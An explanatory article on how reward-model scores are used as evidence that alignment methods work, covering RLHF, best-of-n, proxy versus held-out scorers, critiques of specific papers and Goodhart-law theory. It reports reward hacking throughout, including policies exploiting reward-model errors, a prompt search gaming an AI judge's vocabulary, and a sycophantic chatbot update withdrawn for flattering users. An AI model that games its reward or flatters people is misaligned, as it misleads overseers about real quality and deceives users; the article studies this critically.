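# Reward-model scores as evidence that an alignment method works

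## What a reward-model score is and how it becomes a reported gain

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers of chatbots and other generative systems use reward models in alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. Human judgment is slow and expensive, whereas a reward model can score millions of responses. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, researchers train a reward model to predict their choices, and developers change the system so that its responses score higher.

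Many papers evaluate a method with the same reward model whose score it was designed to raise. The new method's responses score higher than a baseline's, or beat them more often, under that model. These results improve whenever the optimization works, even if people wouldn't like the responses any better.

### Fitting scores to choices

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 64,000 human choices, each between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model to give the higher number to the summary people chose.

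The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Fitting estimates the gap from people's choices, so if 73 people in 100 choose A, the best fit puts A about one point above B. Labelers seldom see the same pair a hundred times, so in practice training penalizes each choice separately. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. With a gap of 1, it is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Training adjusts the network to keep the total penalty small. Because the network takes the text itself as input, it can then score responses that nobody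 has compared.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding a thousand to every score changes no prediction. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out, so an answer that scores 3 on one question may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another. Researchers therefore set the zero by convention, and the conventions differ, so a score of 2 means different things in different papers. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the zero at the average score of their labelers' own demonstrations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it at the average score of the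 starting model's responses.

A one-point score gap nominally means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but the size of the gap can also depend on how careful the labelers were. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that multiply the score gap by a reliability factor for each annotator. A reward model fitted without that factor will absorb it into its scores, so careful labelers push the same two responses further apart than careless ones do. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would serve. That is enough for many purposes, such as picking the best of several responses, but not for comparing how far the scores of two reward models rose.

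### Three ways to push the score up

The best-known way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model under optimization, called the policy, writes a response; the reward model scores it; and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of each response:

reward = score − β × log(new probability of the response / old probability)

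Averaged over the new policy's responses, that logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 1 if every response the new policy writes is 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

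In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the products to sum to 1. An extra point of score makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this relation to train the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

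Best-of-n samples n responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Papers commonly give its KL divergence from that policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. For a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. KL divergence is also not a fair measure of how much optimization different methods apply. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, and they advise against using it to compare the two.

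Best-of-n is the simplest case of reranking, which means using a scorer to choose among candidate outputs from any source. Reward-guided decoding uses the scorer before the text is finished. In blockwise best-of-n, for example, the system samples several versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from it. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches trade-offs between reward and KL similar to those of ordinary best-of-n, with an n ten times smaller.

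Researchers also select by reward-model score in ways that few people would call optimization. Ouyang and colleagues used the score to choose among versions of their supervised model. They also used it to choose a prompt for the GPT-3 baseline, after two of them each spent an hour writing candidates. These choices matter little for their main results, which came from human judges. In a paper that reported the reward-model score itself, each such choice would add a little more optimization toward the reported score.

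Reported gains in reward-model score depend on an imperfect measure. The warning known as Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Who or what does the scoring

Papers report either an average score or a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a scorer ranks the new method's output above a baseline's. Ties count half, so a model matched against itself gets 50%. Rescaling the scores doesn't change a win rate, but the choice of baseline does, and the choice of scorer can change it greatly. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the starting model when the same reward model is used for selection and scoring. It comes close to this limit when the starting model rarely gives the same response twice. For n = 16 the limit is 94%, because best-of-n has 16 of the 17 responses in each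 comparison, and the highest-scoring one will be among those 16 in 16 cases out of 17. A reward model that gave each response a random number would produce the same 94%.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the scorer was used in the optimization. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the method directly optimized against, and this is still true when the score is measured on fresh prompts. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, from over-optimization, where the proxy score also rises on new examples but no longer matches what users want.

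A held-out reward model is one that was not used to train the policy or select its outputs. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes creating one by splitting the preference data in half, fitting a reward model to each half, optimizing the policy against the first model and scoring it with the second. The paper describes the experiment as inconclusive because both models may fail on the same outputs. The second model is an independent scorer only if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, which is unlikely when both models use the same labelers, the same kind of network and halves of one dataset.

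A gold reward model is one whose scores an experiment treats as correct. Gao and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model label 100,000 comparisons, used most of them to train smaller proxies, optimized against those proxies, and then scored the results with the large model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gold model is not used directly in the optimization, though the proxy learns entirely from its labels. Treating the gold model's scores as correct makes exact measurement possible but leaves open how people would have judged the results.

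Researchers also prompt general-purpose language models to grade or compare responses. These language-model judges can be used for training or evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge supplies the training reward by checking responses against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies rechecks the same responses for evaluation only. The panel uses the same criteria, so neither it nor the training judge would detect a flaw in them.

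All other scorers stand in for people, but even human evaluators may not be independent of the optimization. If their choices were used to train the reward model, it already reflects their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Human approval can also mislead in other ways. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that users preferred in trials, though expert testers thought it felt "off". OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with nearly anything.

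### Proxy gain and surviving gain

The numbers below are invented. A team optimizes a model against reward model A, then uses both A and a held-out reward model, B, to score the model before and after optimization.

| Invented example | Reward model A (optimized) | Reward model B (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, mean score | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| New method, mean score | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Raw gain | 3.0 | 0.30 |
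| Spread (standard deviation) of the starting model's scores | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Win rate over the starting model | 86% | 64% |

The proxy gain is the improvement under A, the optimized scorer. The surviving gain is the improvement that remains under an independent scorer. B's column estimates the surviving gain to the extent that B is independent.

The raw gains under A and B can't be compared directly because B's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten would change none of its rankings but would raise its gain from 0.3 to 3.0, the same as A's. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the starting model's scores removes this dependence on scale. The method's gain is then 1.5 standard deviations under A and 0.5 under B, so a third of the gain remains under B, not the tenth found by comparing raw gains. Aouad and colleagues report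 gains this way, measuring from the average of the unselected responses and dividing by a fixed standard deviation of the gold scores.

Standardizing a gain by the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt is safer than using the spread across all prompts, which may be mostly noise from the arbitrary constant each prompt can carry. A held-out scorer with large random errors also has a wide spread, which shrinks its standardized gain even when the improvement is real. The fraction of the gain that remains under B also depends on the measure. The win rates in the table (which assume bell-shaped scores, equally spread for both models) are 36 points above an even split under A and 14 under B, so by this measure the fraction is closer to two fifths than a third.

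Some comparisons between reward-model and gold scores don't require a common scale. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's rating under its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 during part of training, while its rating under the gold scorer fell from 803 to 502. The two scales were fitted separately, so the difference between the ratings is meaningless, but the ratings clearly moved in opposite directions. Rankings of methods can also reverse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models by best-of-n. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave the responses it selected the highest normalized scores of the three, but the gold model scored those responses lowest.

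Most readers of a paper have only the proxy gain in column A. What can they infer from it about the surviving gain?

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) addresses the related question of how much a given amount of optimization improves human-rated quality. Its estimate for a policy that has moved d nats is a√d + bd. The coefficient a is the covariance of the proxy score with human ratings, divided by the proxy's standard deviation and multiplied by √2, so the proxy's scale drops out here too. The coefficient b reflects how good the responses are toward the extremes of the proxy's range, and it can differ between two proxies with the same average correlation with human ratings. Estimating either coefficient requires several human ratings per response, which a paper with only a proxy score does not have. The forecast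 also covers only gentle optimization. Choi and colleagues tested it up to 0.10 nats, while the usual formula puts best-of-2 at 0.19. When they trained a model with DPO, using a separate reward model in place of human raters, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same distance.

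## What published studies report, and the case for reporting it

Many methods build on best-of-n and reward-guided decoding. Some papers on these methods measure success mainly with the reward model that the method optimized, while others use that model to develop the method and a different scorer to test it.

### Which scorers the papers use

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a reward model to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) as a language model writes. At each step they take the k likeliest next tokens, add each in turn to the text so far, and keep the one with the highest combined score:

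combined score = language model's score for the token + w × reward for the text so far

Khanov and colleagues trained the reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of paired chatbot responses in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless one. Its scores matched the crowd workers' choices on about 75% of validation pairs. They used the same model to guide the writing, choose k and w, and score the results. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The abstract reports this figure alongside a GPT-4 evaluation, in which ARGS won or tied 64.33% of comparisons.

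The percentage gain depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. ARGS had an average score of 6.87 at its default settings, which implies a baseline near 5.75. Subtracting 5 from every score would not change any of the method's choices, but it would turn the same improvement into a gain of about 150%.

In a smaller experiment, ARGS also beat greedy decoding when one reward model guided the text and a larger, held-out model scored it. But Khanov and colleagues had trained both models on the same preference data, so the two probably share some errors.

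Best-of-n takes a lot of computation because the system has to write n responses for every one it keeps. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to write directly the kind of response that best-of-n would select. Best-of-n in effect multiplies each response's probability by the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1. With n = 16, a response of median score becomes 32,768 times less likely relative to the highest-scoring one. J-BOND, the practical version of the method, repeatedly trains the model toward the best of two responses from a slowly updated copy of itself. Four rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-16, so the effective n keeps growing during training.

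Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 7B with each. The main text plots the average score under the optimized reward model against KL divergence. J-BOND reaches a higher reward for its KL than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. The conference version, *BOND* (2025), adds an appendix with results from a Gemini judge and four benchmarks.

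Developers often train a model and then use best-of-n sampling when they run it. Ordinary RLHF leaves out that later step, so Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, change the reward to account for it. They also adjust the reward for the case where an attacker samples many responses and keeps the most harmful. They use the training reward as the measure of success in their derivations, but a separate judge in their experiments.

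The most recent of these papers, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), relies least on its own reward model for evidence. When the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, the method inserts a token chosen using the reward model's gradient, and the language model continues from there. The main results are a Gemini judge's assessments, the success rate of attacks, and the accuracy of answers to exam-style questions.

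| Paper | Scorer optimized | Scorers in the results | Claim in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues | Reward model trained on HH-RLHF | The same model; GPT-4 | 19.56% higher average reward; 64.33% wins or ties under GPT-4 |
| Sessa and colleagues | A large existing reward model (Gemma experiments) | The same model in the main text; Gemini and benchmarks in the appendix | 2024: better than other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks. 2025: the approach is effective |
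| Balashankar and colleagues | Reward model used in training | A separate judge | Win rates up to 3–8% better when the model runs with best-of-n or faces repeated attacks |
| Lin and Zhang | Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model | Gemini, attack success and accuracy; the same reward model in the analysis | Better safety, helpfulness and reasoning; more high-quality responses |

### The case for the optimized reward

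If two algorithms maximize the same reward while staying equally close to the starting model, the one that reaches the higher reward is the better optimizer, so the optimized reward is the right measure for comparing them. Human ratings would reflect both how well each algorithm optimized and how good a target the reward model was. The better algorithm might even be rated lower, because it had exploited the reward model's mistakes more thoroughly. Treating the reward model as the truth isolates how well each algorithm optimizes. The result also stays useful when someone builds a better reward model, since the same algorithm can optimize that one instead.

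When Khanov and colleagues increased w, the weight given to the reward in each token choice, the average reward of the finished responses rose to a peak and then fell. They suspect that a large w favors tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole response. Since giving the reward more weight does not guarantee a higher final score, a higher score is evidence that the search works.

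In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show how much this approach can establish. They assume a true reward and ask which policy wins most often against the starting model at a given KL divergence from it. They measure success by win rate because, unlike average reward, it doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

The answer depends on each response's percentile, meaning the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. The two policies multiply a response's old probability as follows, where c sets the KL divergence and the optimal policy's products are then rescaled to sum to 1:

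optimal policy: e^(c × percentile)

best-of-n: n × percentile^(n − 1)

The formulas look different but give nearly the same results. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons, and the optimal policy at the same KL wins 67.6%. At the KL of best-of-16, both win 94.1%, so no algorithm can achieve a noticeably higher win rate than best-of-16 at that KL. Researchers could hardly have established this by asking people to compare responses.

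The proof works for any reward, even random numbers, so it is a good result about algorithms but not evidence that the reward is any good. In a practical example, Lin and Zhang ran best-of-64 with two pairings of a language model and a reward model. In either pairing, best-of-64 can win up to 98.5% of comparisons with a single response when the reward model that selects its response also judges the comparison.

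They then measured how often an attacker could get a harmful answer by writing the first words of that answer for the model. With the larger language model and the stronger reward model, best-of-64 cut the attack success rate from 54.0% to 34.3%. With the smaller pair, the rate went from 67.8% to 65.9%, a change no bigger than the variation between runs. The language models also differed, so the reward models may not explain the whole difference.

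Comparing optimizers by reward is also fair only if every method had the same target. Khanov and colleagues report average rewards of 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 5.65 for DPO. The reward model that produced these scores was also used to guide ARGS and train PPO. DPO never used it, so its lower score may reflect a different target rather than weaker optimization. The comparison also reports diversity and coherence but not KL divergence, which an optimizer comparison would need.

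The comparison between J-BOND and REINFORCE meets these conditions much better. Both algorithms start from the same model and optimize the same reward, and the plots show the KL. Gao and colleagues' warning against using KL to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n applies less here because both methods train the policy.

Researchers still have to decide which summary of the reward to compare, such as the average or the win rate. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that earlier approaches to choosing among sampled responses are suboptimal when the goal is win rate. An algorithm that is best for average reward may not be best for win rate, even when both are computed with the same reward model.

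### From higher reward to better alignment

The case for reporting reward-model scores supports the claim that a method optimizes better, but not the claim that the resulting model is better aligned. The published studies sometimes move from the first claim to the second within a paragraph.

Khanov and colleagues carefully define a higher average reward as indicating closer alignment with "the attributes represented in the reward model". They then report a shift toward higher rewards and conclude that ARGS steers text toward "more desirable outputs". That conclusion depends on the reward model giving higher scores to more desirable text. Unlike the average reward, the GPT-4 comparison provides evidence about whether it does.

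Sessa and colleagues describe their training objective, which combines two ways of measuring the distance to best-of-n, as "producing better aligned policies". The experiment behind this claim used news summaries and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. It measured how closely the trained model matched best-of-n and how highly its summaries ranked under the same reward model. These are good measures of whether the training worked as intended, but they don't test whether readers would find the summaries better, or even whether the summaries were more accurate.

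"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" also conjectures that J-BOND's reliance on ranks makes it more robust to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing the task well. A plot of the optimized reward can't test this, because successful reward hacking would also raise the curve. The paper counts it as an advantage that J-BOND "continuously improves the reward", but warns that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimization. Since J-BOND's effective n grows throughout training, true quality could peak and decline without any visible change in the reward curve.

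The appendix to the 2025 version gives some outside evidence from a Gemini judge, which compared the trained models with three other language models on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge, against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemini judge, against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gemini judge, against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
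| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 28% |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3% | 54.1% |

Sessa and colleagues describe J-BOND as "consistently and significantly" better on both kinds of test. It does better every time, but the judge's average ratings differ by at most 0.03. The table gives no margin of error and shows only the best checkpoint, or saved version, of each model. The improvement in school mathematics is much larger. The claim that BOND outperforms other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks appears in the 2024 abstract but not in the 2025 one.

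The abstract of *BoNBoN* changed in a similar way. The preprint describes a model "preferred to the base policy", while the conference version describes one that "achieves high win rates". The newer wording sounds less like a statement about people, but readers still can't tell from either abstract who or what judged the outputs.

Lin and Zhang infer quality from reward, but their paper also gives a reason to distrust that inference. They generated candidate passages for 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that their method's candidates scored higher under the Skywork reward model than ordinary samples did. They take this as evidence of wider "coverage of high-quality responses". They then gave best-of-n increasing amounts of computation on the same test, with the same language and reward models. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and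 then declined. Their own method's accuracy continued to improve, which supports their claim better than the higher rewards do.

### The reward models behind earlier results

Reward-model scores can support a valid comparison of optimizers even when the reward model is poor, but they can support a claim about better responses only when it is good. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) checked several reward models used in earlier alignment studies.

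Liu and colleagues began by cleaning HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair four times, without regard to the crowd workers' original choice. They kept a pair only if GPT-4 favored the same response at least three times, and they removed pairs with a toxic preferred response, two identical responses or an empty one. They then measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the better response. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

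GPT-J, a reward model from earlier work, was right on 66.5% of the mixed test set but only 45.3% of the harmlessness set. Starling-34B did best, with 80.2% and 77.3%. Beaver-7B was right on 25.4% of one of the helpfulness sets, which is so far below chance that it may have been measuring something other than helpfulness.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4. Of the pairs that Liu and colleagues kept in the mixed test set, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers' choice on 3,475 and disagreed on 1,376. If the clean labels follow GPT-4 throughout, a reward model that matched every original human choice would score only 72%, and only 62% on harmlessness. GPT-J's 66.5% looks less poor next to 72%, and Starling-34B's 80.2% is above it. The smaller Starling-7B comes from a project on learning from AI feedback, which may help it on a test labeled by an AI.

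In a second check, which didn't depend on GPT-4's labels, three postgraduates scored responses from a language model that Liu and colleagues had trained with PPO. Liu and colleagues divided each test set into five parts and compared the average human score for each part with the average reward-model score. Agreement was poor for GPT-J and reasonable for Starling-34B. This supports their view that GPT-J is a bad evaluator, but five averages per test set are a coarse comparison, because a reward model can match people on averages and still misrank many individual responses.

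They also trained Alpaca-7B separately against each of four reward models, one of which was Starling-7B. Starling-34B produced the "alignment reward score" for the results. If the two Starling models share errors, this score would favor the policy trained with Starling-7B. People and GPT-4 also compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, which provides a way to check for this bias.

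| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on the mixed test set | Score from Starling-34B after training | Human judges: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.2% | −7.7 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

The human results put the four policies in the same order, although Starling-7B ranks above Pythia-6.9B only because it lost less often. On helpfulness prompts, Starling-34B scored the Pythia-trained policy higher than the one trained with Starling-7B, its smaller relative (−7.2 against −7.5), so the family connection doesn't seem to have produced the ranking. The table has no row for Alpaca-7B before this training, so it ranks the four reward models but doesn't show how much any of them improved the model.

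Of the four reward models, Beaver-7B gave the highest average reward during training but led to the worst policy, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and led to the best. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' inaccuracy, but the models' different scales could produce the same pattern even if all four were accurate. Under either explanation, comparing training rewards from different reward models doesn't show which policy is better.

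Liu and colleagues hypothesize that unreliable reward models account for some of the "seemingly impressive numerical results" in alignment research. They write that many studies evaluate alignment with such models, but they don't report how many do, or how many use the same reward model for both optimization and evaluation. A handful of papers on closely related methods isn't enough to establish that second number.

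## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect score

Choosing responses by their score raises the score whether or not the responses get better. For best-of-n, researchers can use probability theory to calculate the size of this rise before running an experiment, and to identify what they would need to know about a reward model to calculate how much quality rises with the score.

### The win rate a scorer gives its own choices

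If the same scorer picks the best of n answers and judges the comparisons, best-of-n beats the starting model n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, even if the scores are random. Only ties can lower this figure. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. As n grows, best-of-n soon answers 1 nearly every time, but so does the starting model half the time. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate levels off at 75%. A win rate below n/(n + 1) shows that the scorer often gives equal scores, but it is not evidence about whether the scorer is good.

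Other ways of selecting have the same property. For example, a system can keep sampling until a response reaches a cutoff score. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction w of the starting model's responses reach the cutoff, the win rate is 1 − w/2. With a cutoff that one response in 16 reaches, the system needs 16 samples on average and wins 97% of comparisons, again under any scorer without ties.

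### How much quality rises with the score

Suppose that, among the responses to one prompt, proxy scores and true quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve) with a correlation of ρ. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 therefore raises the proxy score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations and true quality by an average of 1.77 × ρ standard deviations.

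The true win rate takes one more step. If the selected response scores s standard deviations above the mean, the chance that it is really better than a fresh response is

Φ(ρs / √(2 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Averaging over the scores that best-of-16 selects gives the last column of this table.

| Correlation between proxy and quality | Pairs of responses they rank the same way | Rise in quality (standard deviations) | Win rate under the proxy | True win rate |
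|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.77 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.24 | 94% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.53 | 94% | 65% |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 94% | 50% |

Selection depends on how well the reward model's scores correlate with quality among responses to the same prompt. Scores could correlate well with quality across a whole dataset just because the model recognizes which prompts tend to get good answers, but that wouldn't help in choosing among 16 answers to one prompt.

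Gao and colleagues describe the same shrinkage with a formula. They treat the proxy score as true quality X plus independent noise Z, and find that

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Selecting on an imperfect score favors lucky noise as well as quality, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, quality accounts for half the variance of the proxy score. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy score by 2.5 points, of which 1.25 are better quality and 1.25 are noise. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy rises by 1.77 and quality by 1.25. The gain in quality is therefore 71% of the proxy's gain in standard deviations, which equals the correlation between them, and 50% in raw points, which equals the correlation squared. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking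 in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

This formula never predicts a decline, however strong the noise. The variance ratio is positive and the same at every score, so each further point of proxy score adds the same fraction of a point of quality. The formula assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the noise either does too or stays within a narrow range. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so they conclude that some other kind of error must have been involved.

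Letting the noise depend on quality isn't enough to produce that pattern while everything stays bell-shaped. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the rate at which quality rises with an increasingly demanding cutoff on the proxy:

(Var(quality) + Cov(quality, error)) / Var(proxy)

Selecting on the proxy raises quality whenever quality varies more than the error does. Selection can lower quality if the error varies more and tends to be higher when quality is lower. When it does, the proxy is negatively correlated with quality, so selection does harm from the start. Quality never rises first and falls later.

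Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between proxy and quality fades to zero among the highest-scoring responses, even as their average quality keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. With an overall correlation of 0.7, the correlation within the top sixteenth of scores is about 0.35. Selection may therefore still have been useful even if human ratings barely correlate with reward-model scores among the selected outputs.

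### Errors that selection seeks out

Selecting on an imperfect score lowers true quality only if the score's errors are worse among the responses that selection favors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the first two correctly relative to each other but gives the worst response the highest score. That response is rare, so the scores still correlate positively with quality across ordinary output.

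The original example is about RLHF, but best-of-n is easier to work through by hand. Suppose the starting model writes the good response 49.5% of the time, the middling one 49.5% of the time, and the bad one 1% of the time.

| n | Bad response selected | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.551 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.617 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.623 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.629 | 0.66 |
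| 256 | 92% | 0.638 | 0.44 |

At first, extra samples mostly help the system avoid the middling response. By n = 5 it almost never chooses that response, and the score can rise further only if it finds the bad one. At n = 64 the output is worse than with no selection, though the proxy score has risen at every step.

If a reward model is wrong on the top fraction x of its scores, best-of-n selects a response from that region with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n. For the top 5%, this is 56% at n = 16 and 92% at n = 50. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. Their proxy matched the true reward except at the top of its range, where they made higher scores correspond to lower quality. When the faulty region was the top 5%, a softer rule that favors high scores without always taking the highest obtained about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n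 = 50.

Reward models can naturally acquire errors of this kind through what Gao and colleagues call extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better among the responses a reward model was trained on, so it learns to favor length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths, making an answer longer no longer improves it. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the declines in their experiments.

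Some errors are harmless. For example, if a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, best-of-n still makes the same choices. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to argue that the size of an error matters less than which responses it affects. The distance a policy has moved from its starting point isn't a reliable guide to harm either. A small move can shift probability onto nearby responses that the reward model scores wrongly, while a large move can lead to responses that it scores accurately.

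Wahi also describes a production system in which an automatic search revised the prompt to score better with a judge. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt adopted vocabulary the judge scored highly. The system's precision in identifying defects, which measures its actual task, did not change.

### Heavy tails

Extreme errors can undo the benefit of selection even if they are unrelated to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average quality of responses above a proxy cutoff eventually approaches what it would be without selection as the cutoff rises. The proof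 requires a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, but the usual examples meet it. A very high score is nearly always due to a very large error, so it reveals almost nothing about the response's quality. With light enough tails, independent errors and no upper limit on quality, average quality instead rises without limit.

KL penalties are meant to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the starting model, but Kwa and colleagues show that they can fail. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses once in a thousand times gains at least one point of average reward, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.013 nats. A policy that writes responses with errors above a million once in a million times also gains at least one point, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. A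 policy can therefore gain the point with an arbitrarily small divergence, and its ordinary responses needn't improve at all. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t, each of these two policies would have a divergence of about 1 nat.

Best-of-n is less exposed because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the average reward of best-of-n by a power of log n, which grows slowly. The bound covers some heavy tails but not ones as heavy as 1/t³. It limits only how far the score can rise, and even a modest rise can be mostly error.

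*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. Keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true goal, risks being counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping roughly the top half. Best-of-16 is about as selective as keeping the top 6%, which would require a correlation of 0.998. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, a correlation of 0.9 would be more than good enough for best-of-16, so the correlation alone isn't enough to determine whether selection is safe.

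Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model with Starling. Most of the distributions looked close to a bell curve, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would wrongly score highly. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

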